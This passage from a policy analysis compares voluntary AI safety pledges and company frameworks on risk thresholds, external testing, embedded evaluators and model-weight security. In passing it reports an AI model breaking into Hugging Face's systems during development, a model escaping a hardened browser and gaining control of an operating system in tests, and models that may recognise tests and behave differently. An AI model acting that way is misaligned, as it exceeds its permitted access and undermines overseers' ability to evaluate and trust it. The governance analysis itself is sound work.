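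The ambition was largely unmet. The statement that leaders issued in Paris in February 2025 set no thresholds for severe risk, and companies continued to write their own. The US did not sign the statement, and neither did the UK, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit.

### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks show how much a company decides for itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, addresses severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels of cyber capability. "High" includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened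 target from a general goal.

| Step | What OpenAI does | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides whether a model might plausibly reach a threshold | An internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases |
| Automated tests | Compares results with levels chosen beforehand that suggest a model may have crossed the threshold | OpenAI picks the tests and the levels |
| Deeper checks | Uses expert attackers or outside evaluators | The group decides whether to ask for them |
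| Finding | The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold | It uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence |
| Safeguards | Staff list ways the harm could occur, match each to a safeguard and set a measure of success | The group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Decision | OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them | Leaders can overrule the group |

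The tests use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, along with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more from the same model.

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that preliminary results for its model Astra were too strong to rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at that level, the first time the company had done so for any model. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened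 browser when the browser opened a web file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading, since one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Its judgement about what to do next is harder to assess. Under the framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress.

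OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and on 28 August the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. The duty to halt depends on OpenAI's own finding that a model is Critical, so the company had little left to halt by the time it made that finding about Astra.

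OpenAI restricted the release, planning to give a small group of testers the advanced cyber capabilities first and then extend them to defenders through an access programme. In tests that included attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI added monitoring to catch some of the rest. *Path to Astra* gives no minimum refusal rate, so readers cannot tell why 91.5% is enough. OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

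Releasing a Critical model is compatible with the Seoul wording if the safeguards work as OpenAI claims, because a company may proceed when it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. OpenAI came closer to the last Seoul step later in the autumn, when it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms the delay.

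### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

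OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. In the invented example, a model with 15 points of remaining risk exceeds the threshold of 10. If a rival has already released a similar model with 40 points, holding back the first model may prevent very little harm, because attackers will use the rival's.

The Seoul commitments have no such exception. Their thresholds concern the risks "posed by a model or system", which most naturally means this model's own 15 points, whatever anyone else has released. OpenAI could reply that the text allows thresholds based on "other relevant risk factors", and that it published the exception in advance in its framework. That reply is plausible, but accepting it would let the least careful developer loosen everyone's limits. OpenAI would still have to stay more protective than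 the rival, but that only requires it to do better than the least careful developer.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy combined a pledge to pause with a similar exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". But a footnote allowed that if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, and would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk.

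Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. The current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, for instance, it promises to keep its existing protections or better ones. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such models will not make the people who use or steal them significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

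Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but did not cross this threshold would not trigger either promise.

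Uncertainty about rivals therefore has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only once it has good evidence about its competitors, and the company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the rewrite:

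- Thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models appear before such trials finish.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety.
- Some later safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

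The policy also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. An executive made a similar point to TIME, questioning unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

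This is a serious argument, but it is awkward for Anthropic because, in accepting the Seoul commitments, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all made the same promise not to proceed. The argument makes sense only if Anthropic doubted that the others would keep the promise, or worried about developers such as DeepSeek that had never made it.

The new policy also uses a different test from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to continue only if the risk stayed below their threshold. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports explaining whether it believes a model's benefits justify the remaining risks. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. This is more scrutiny than the Seoul text requires, but under the new test a company could proceed with a risk above its threshold if it judged that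 the benefits outweighed it.

Anthropic's best defence is the sentence that lets approaches evolve, since the company published both the change and its reasons. But that sentence concerns approaches to "meeting" the Seoul outcomes, so it more naturally covers a new way of keeping the promise than a decision to drop part of it. Otherwise a company could discard any paragraph by explaining why. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the rewrite, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. It is more accurate to say that the policy no longer matches the Seoul promise. Anthropic maintains that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals continued, and that it would still strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

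### Common thresholds, proposed again

By the end of 2026 the companies were asking for something like the shared thresholds that the ministers had failed to produce. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. They want common standards that require a company to show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a set capability threshold, so that careful companies no longer lose ground to less careful ones. They left open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments might have.

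OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Developers can track this single number during training, which would help with the problem in the Seoul commitments of deciding whether to develop a model before it exists. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

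## External testing and government access to models

Most decisions about thresholds are as hard for outsiders to check as OpenAI's perplexity figures, because the same company writes the test, runs it and interprets the result. External testing lets someone outside the company examine the model. All four core instruments cover it, but they differ on who does the testing, when it happens, what access testers get, who sees the results and whether a bad result can stop a release.

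### Five questions for four texts

The last two rows of the table use the obligation scale.

| Question | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing pledge | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Company staff and independent experts | Company staff and independent outsiders | Developers, while governments see that external evaluations happen | Company staff and outsiders, possibly including governments |
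| When? | No stated time, but for every major public release | At several stages, especially before deployment | Before and after deployment | No stated time for outside tests |
| With what access? | Unspecified | Secure environments and traceable records | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Who sees the results? | The public, through company reports | The public, through company reports | Other governments, where sharing is safe | The public, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets |
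| Can testers stop a release? | No | No | No | No |
| External testing | 3, promised | 2, encouraged | 2, encouraged | 3, promised |
| Government access before release | 0, absent | 0, absent | 1, mentioned | 1, mentioned |

The White House text leaves testing to the companies. They promised a red-teaming regime "drawing on independent domain experts", which might mean asking a virologist whether a chatbot's answers would help someone grow a pathogen. But the text does not define independence, so a company could choose and pay the expert, and forbid publication, without breaking its promise. Governments are involved only through the second commitment, on information sharing. Officials might hear about a dangerous result, but the text does not provide for them to test the model themselves.

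The G7 came closest to describing what a tester needs. Under the first action of its code, developers should support testing by making datasets, processes and decisions traceable, which would help an outsider find out why a model behaves as it does. The G7 advised companies to share information such as evaluation reports with public authorities "as appropriate", but it did not suggest that governments run tests.

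At Bletchley, governments took on a role in external testing, but nobody asked companies to hand over a model. The UK government's statement of the session records "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". A government could fulfil this role by confirming that a private laboratory had run the tests. The role covers models that developers build in the government's own country, although other governments remain free to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries.

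A company that involved no outsiders in assessing risk could comply with paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments (in AGORA's copy) by saying so. It would still break the introduction's promise of external red-teaming, though hiring a single contractor might satisfy that promise. Paragraph I lists evaluations by home governments among the results that companies should consider "as appropriate".

None of the four texts commits a company to giving a government an unreleased model or allows an outside tester to stop a release. Even the Seoul promise not to proceed depends on the company's own assessment.

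### Early access for the British institute

The promise of access was separate from the Bletchley statement. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, before the summit the UK had obtained commitments from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give its institute their latest advanced models before release. These are probably the four developers that Computer Weekly counted. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that six months later, model evaluation had become the dominant approach for such institutes.

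According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

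Whether a company broke its word depends on what it had promised. Meta is not among the four companies in the Ada Lovelace Institute's account, and it promised no access in the Bletchley statement. The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic is more serious if they made the separate commitment. But unlike the core instruments, any such commitment has no published text, so outsiders can't tell which models it covered or how early the companies had to share them.

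The companies' home countries may explain part of the pattern. Google DeepMind is based in London, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American. Since the Bletchley statement assigns external evaluation to the government of the country where a model is developed, an American company could have argued that its own government should test its models first. British officials plainly expected to test American models too, because they were preparing their institute to test the next generation of models and most of the developers at the session were American.

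The report may also have missed some tests. An institute can test an unreleased model without announcing it, and the developer may not want to confirm that the model exists. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, because Clark answered by explaining the difficulty, and weaker for OpenAI and Meta.

### The American agreements

The American institute negotiated agreements with individual companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave the US government early access to models, which the White House commitments of about a year earlier had not mentioned.

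In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from its parent agency, NIST. That gave CAISI agreements with five of the nine companies in the Bletchley statement. The announcements do not include Amazon, Inflection, Meta or Mistral, though Mistral is French, so the US is not its home government.

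NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is much better evidence of delivery than anything from the UK in early 2024. But the total does not show how many tests took place before release, how many models each company submitted or what the testers found. NIST also describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary, so a company is free to release a model after a bad result.

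### What "access" can mean

"Pre-deployment access" could mean a month with a full model or an afternoon with a chat window. The difference can reverse a test's result. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 60% of attempts without safeguards, and its safeguards block 95% of the requests. A tester with the safeguards on would succeed in 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of attempts.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ of them is

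$$(1 - 0.03)^n$$

With 20 attempts, there is about a 54% chance that the model fails every time and an honest tester reports no successes. It takes 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At three hours each, run one after another, these would take more than 12 days of continuous testing. A tester who received the model three days before launch could not finish before launch unless the company let many copies run at once. With the safeguards off, five attempts would miss the ability only about 1% of the time.

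Both rates are useful because the 3% estimates what an ordinary user could get from the model, and the 60% estimates what someone could get after stealing the weights or finding a way around the safeguards. A company could publish only the lower figure and still truthfully claim that outsiders had tested the model before release.

The form of access also affects which tests are possible. A tester using an interface sends requests and reads the replies. A tester with the weights, or comparable access inside the company, can also retrain the model to stop refusing and study its internal calculations. These methods are especially useful if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Companies have reason to be careful about sharing weights, because each extra copy could be stolen. Testers can avoid making copies by working on the developer's premises, but they then depend on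 the developer for equipment and permission.

Testers also need to be free to publish their findings. A government institute may have good reason to keep instructions for an attack secret, but if it publishes nothing, the public learns only that a test took place. When the evaluator is private, secrecy may protect trade secrets as well as safety. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaks. Details that a company regards as valuable intellectual property may also be needed to judge a model's risks.

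Companies could at least publish the terms of external testing. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), which builds on the Seoul commitments, proposes that developers disclose which outside bodies evaluate a model, what resources they have and how many weeks or months they get. Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, a company can report only that outsiders took part. With these details, readers could tell a serious test from a token one and compare companies.

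### Why evaluators wanted to move in

Longer and deeper tests would still come too late if they began only when the model was finished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made this case in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo gives three reasons why this is insufficient:

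1. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public gets it.
2. Risk depends on a company's procedures as well as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.
3. Models may recognise that they are being tested.

Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which happened during development, long before a final check would take place. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. But its point about timing still holds, because a test just before release would have missed the break-in even if companies had fully honoured the Bletchley plan to test models before and after deployment. The Hiroshima code's advice to test at several stages of a system's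 life fits the problem better, although the G7 did not say that outsiders should be present at each one.

### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies signed a White House accord that month that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The first arrangements followed in October and November.

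| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations, attempts to provoke failures, and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access |
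| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

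Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The table draws on Reuters, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and two accounts by the evaluators themselves, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does. METR's terms achieve much of this. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these in public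 without revealing the redacted material.

Not every evaluator Anthropic names works under those terms. Reuters described three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish on terms like METR's but receive less information. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and cannot publish without approval. A claim that Anthropic "has embedded evaluators" could therefore refer to very different arrangements.

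OpenAI gives its assessors less access than Altman promised. They can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, described this access as very narrow. She said only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

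Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. This weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, because an employee who wants to raise a concern privately with an evaluator would first have to tell the company. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can follow a process to obtain company statements about things they learn informally.

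The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented it as a way of living up to the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. His reading is fair on the evidence so far, because evaluators who can speak only to approved staff do not have ordinary employee access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, however, so the company may yet widen access.

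Apollo Research's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which gives outsiders a way to judge the rest of the agreement. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency". If Apollo reports that it found no sign of subversion, readers should also be able to learn which models and records it could not see. Apollo's four months of work will run into 2027, so the value of this right is still unproven.

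Independence is harder to secure, because the developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic. But it appears to fail a stricter rule that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine.

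Even under the terms Reuters describes, METR cannot halt a training run or a release. It can put pressure on Anthropic by publishing a warning and objecting to redactions, but the company decides whether to proceed, as it did under the four earlier pledges.

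## Securing model weights and releasing them openly

Outside testing and trained refusals help only while the developer controls the model. The developer loses that control if someone steals the weights or if it publishes them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so anyone who obtains the weights could strip the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted copy. The pledges include a fair amount about theft but almost nothing about publishing weights.

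### The White House clause

In the heading of the third White House commitment, companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the paragraph below it covers "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope". Because "unreleased" describes the weights, a chatbot that millions of people use through a website still has unreleased weights if they never leave the company's servers. The July scope limit makes it less certain that the commitment protects those weights, because it covers only models more powerful than those already released. If that comparison is updated as new models come out, a model drops out of scope on the day its developer launches it, even though its weights are still as attractive to thieves.

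Companies promise to limit access to model weights to people "whose job function requires it". This should exclude sales staff, but each company decides whose job requires access, and a laboratory could include every researcher.

They also promise a "robust insider threat detection program" to spot staff who might steal or leak the weights. The program has to match the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. That standard is probably demanding for Google, but a start-up that guards all its secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still keep the promise.

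Finally, they promise to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The text does not specify which attackers the environment must withstand, so a server that could stop an amateur hacker but not a foreign intelligence agency could qualify.

These measures are meant to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". A company that chooses to publish its weights has sanctioned the release, so it doesn't break the commitment. For example, if lax access controls let an employee leak a covered Meta model the day before its planned publication, Meta would arguably have broken its commitment, even though it could publish the same weights a day later without breaking it.

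The July fact sheet in AGORA has slightly stronger wording, in which the companies agree it is vital that weights be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The first condition repeats the idea of unsanctioned release. The second adds that companies should consider security before publishing, which the commitments do not require. But agreeing that something is vital is weaker than promising to do it, and a single meeting could count as considering the risks. The White House used the same sentence in September for the second round of companies, which included Stability, a publisher of open-weight image models.

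Ee and O'Brien attribute the phrase "only when intended" to the commitment itself, but it appears only in the fact sheet. Their main point is correct for both documents, since neither explains how a company should decide whether to publish its model weights.

### The Hiroshima and Seoul versions

| Instrument | What companies should protect | How | Deliberate publication | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
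| White House commitments | Unreleased weights of covered models | Access by job, insider detection, secure storage | No limit | 3, promised |
| Hiroshima code | Weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | The same, plus physical security, a process for managing vulnerabilities, and regular reviews | No specific advice | 2, encouraged |
| Bletchley testing pledge | Nothing | – | – | 0, absent |
| Seoul commitments | Unreleased weights of frontier models | Unspecified safeguards against hackers and insiders | Depends on each company's thresholds | 3, promised |

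The sixth action of the G7 code has the fullest list. It adds "unauthorized access" to "unsanctioned release", which matters because an intruder can misuse a model on the company's own servers without copying it. The G7 was also sensible to include algorithms, because a company can secure its weights and still lose the know-how for making them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how, unlike weights, is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

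One sentence in the code could discourage open release. The G7 advises storing "the model weights of advanced AI systems" with limited access, which is impossible for weights that anyone can download, and leaves out the word "unreleased". The omission is more likely loose drafting than policy, because the next paragraph again refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments adopted only the heading of the White House clause. Paragraph III of AGORA's copy of their text again refers to "unreleased" weights. That word implies that companies will release some weights, so the drafters seem to have taken open release for granted.

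### Could a Seoul threshold forbid publication?

The Seoul promise not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks exceed the company's threshold would cover open release if publishing weights counts as deploying. The text doesn't define deployment, but making a model available to everyone very likely qualifies. Companies may also define thresholds by "deployment contexts", so the same model could be acceptable as a hosted service and intolerable as a download.

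In the earlier invented example, safeguards cut a model's risk from 50 to 5, below the threshold of 10. If the company publishes the weights and attackers remove the safeguards, the risk returns to 50. The Seoul text advises companies to consider "foreseeable" misuse, which plainly includes removing safeguards, so the threshold rules out publication.

If the risk threshold is 10, a model that scores 6 without safeguards is below it on release day. The score would rise to 12 if better tools and retraining methods doubled what an attacker could get from the model within two years. A company that hosts the model could then add safeguards or withdraw it, but a company that had published the weights could do neither, because it can't recall the copies. A company that expects such a doubling should publish only models that score below 5 on release day. The Seoul text doesn't mention any such margin.

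Meta's framework is a good test of whether the Seoul commitments can limit open release, because Meta accepted them and has published the weights of some of its most advanced models. The framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, restricts a "critical" model to a small number of experts and a "high" one to a core research team. Meta can't publish either without abandoning those limits, so a Seoul threshold can forbid publication, at least on paper. For "moderate" models, security "will depend on the release strategy", which leaves room for open release.

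Meta decides which level a model reaches, though, based on how far the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already published a model that gives the same help, Meta could conclude that its own adds nothing unique.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a more direct exception. A model that has crossed one of its misuse thresholds may still be acceptable if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google also considers whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but the Seoul test does not include benefits. Google could reply that its thresholds mark where closer scrutiny begins, not where risk becomes intolerable. Its framework would then need a second threshold for intolerable risk, and the exception makes it hard to see where that threshold is.

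At the end of 2025, the METR index listed Mistral, a French developer known for open-weight models, among six Seoul signatories without a published safety framework, along with Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Mistral had therefore broken its promise to set risk thresholds by February 2025. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't argue that any particular release broke its promise not to proceed if it couldn't keep risks below the threshold.

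### Why the brokers left the question open

Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders hold developers to account and lets many people look for flaws, according to Ee and O'Brien's summary of the debate. With open weights, researchers can run deeper tests without the developer's permission. Supporters of controlled access worry more about misuse by people whom a company's monitoring would stop. Both sides also have business reasons for their views.

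The case for releasing weights openly is strong when a model can't help anyone cause severe harm, because an attacker gains little by removing its safeguards. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the developer can't take back the weights if the release was a mistake. The two positions differ mainly on how close current models are to that capability, and on how much one more release adds to what attackers can already get.

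Ee and O'Brien found it unsurprising that the seven companies of July 2023 reached no consensus on open release, since Meta published advanced models and most of the others were reluctant to. Meta and OpenAI could both accept a promise limited to "unreleased" weights. The brokers of the Seoul commitments had an even harder job because Mistral and Zhipu also signed, but they probably avoided the dispute by letting each company set its own thresholds.

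### What a checkable promise would contain

Terms such as "robust" and "appropriately secure" mean little unless they specify the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, does this with five security levels. The company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains in a summary of the same title that the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The definitions below follow *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), and the last column gives the levels in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework.

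| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Google DeepMind's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Models that add to weapons, cyber or manipulation risks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Models that speed up AI research |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Models that automate AI research |
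| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those powers (a plausible claim, not a likelihood) | – |

A security level sets a goal, but inspectors also need something they can measure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards such as a network with no connection to the outside world, isolated "weight enclaves" that run only approved code, a rule that no one works alone in the most sensitive areas, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave.

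The cap is the easiest to understand. If the weights take up $S$ bytes and the connection carries $B$ bits per second, copying them out takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

seconds. One terabyte of weights, an invented but convenient figure, takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a cap of one megabit per second it takes 93 days, and at a tenth of that speed about two and a half years, which gives the company time to notice. An auditor can measure the cap without learning anything about the model. It wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, which is why the standard also has rules about people.

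A checkable version of the White House clause might therefore apply from the day a model crosses a stated threshold. The company would commit to keep the model's weights behind a one-megabit cap, require two people to approve any copy, and hire outsiders each year to try to steal the weights. It would publish whether they succeeded, but not how. For open releases, the company could promise that, some weeks before releasing the weights, it would publish its estimate of the risk with all safeguards removed.

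The standard is still a preliminary draft, and its backers hope to make SL5, the strictest level, achievable by 2028 or 2029. They don't know whether private vetting of staff can be good enough without government help, and the cap might rule out training one model across several sites. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of the companies' safety plans, argues that SL5 would slow a company down so much that none will adopt it alone, so strong security requires coordination. A joint pledge was the obvious place to set a common level, but neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets one.

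### What the frameworks promise

By December 2025, eleven of the twelve frameworks METR compared covered weight security (Naver's did not). The eleven differ mainly in whether the company says which attackers it aims to stop.

| Company | Attackers the company aims to withstand | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that don't single it out | State programmes that target it, and insiders who can request access to systems that process weights |
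| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | For misuse risks, those at SL2 plus insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | States |
| Microsoft, high-risk models | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | States |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | States |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | None named | Six areas of good practice with no stated level |

Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+" in the 17 April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, according to Frontier Risk's analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The 2025 version had already left the highest level, SL4, to "the frontier AI field as a whole", so Google had not promised to reach it alone.

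AI Lab Watch argues that Anthropic's exception for insiders is larger than it looks, because many employees probably fall under it and an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In July 2026, it reported on its Transparency Hub that two-party controls protect its models, with access checks for each user. An inspector could verify a two-party rule, but this is still the company's own account.

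Few outsiders can confirm any of these claims, and companies scored low on weight security in Wang and colleagues' assessment. AI Lab Watch adds that a company can't easily prove its security level even if it wants to, so each has reason to suspect its rivals of cutting corners. Audits would help if the results were public. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to share audit findings with its own management. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the leading companies' newer frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

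Laws now cover part of this subject. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer, so a company that publishes its weights again has nothing to explain under that item. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer to a test for open release. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, and they must take their release strategy into account. Fine-tuning is further training that can remove a model's refusals, and anyone who downloads open weights can attempt it.

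## Reporting to the public and sharing information on threats

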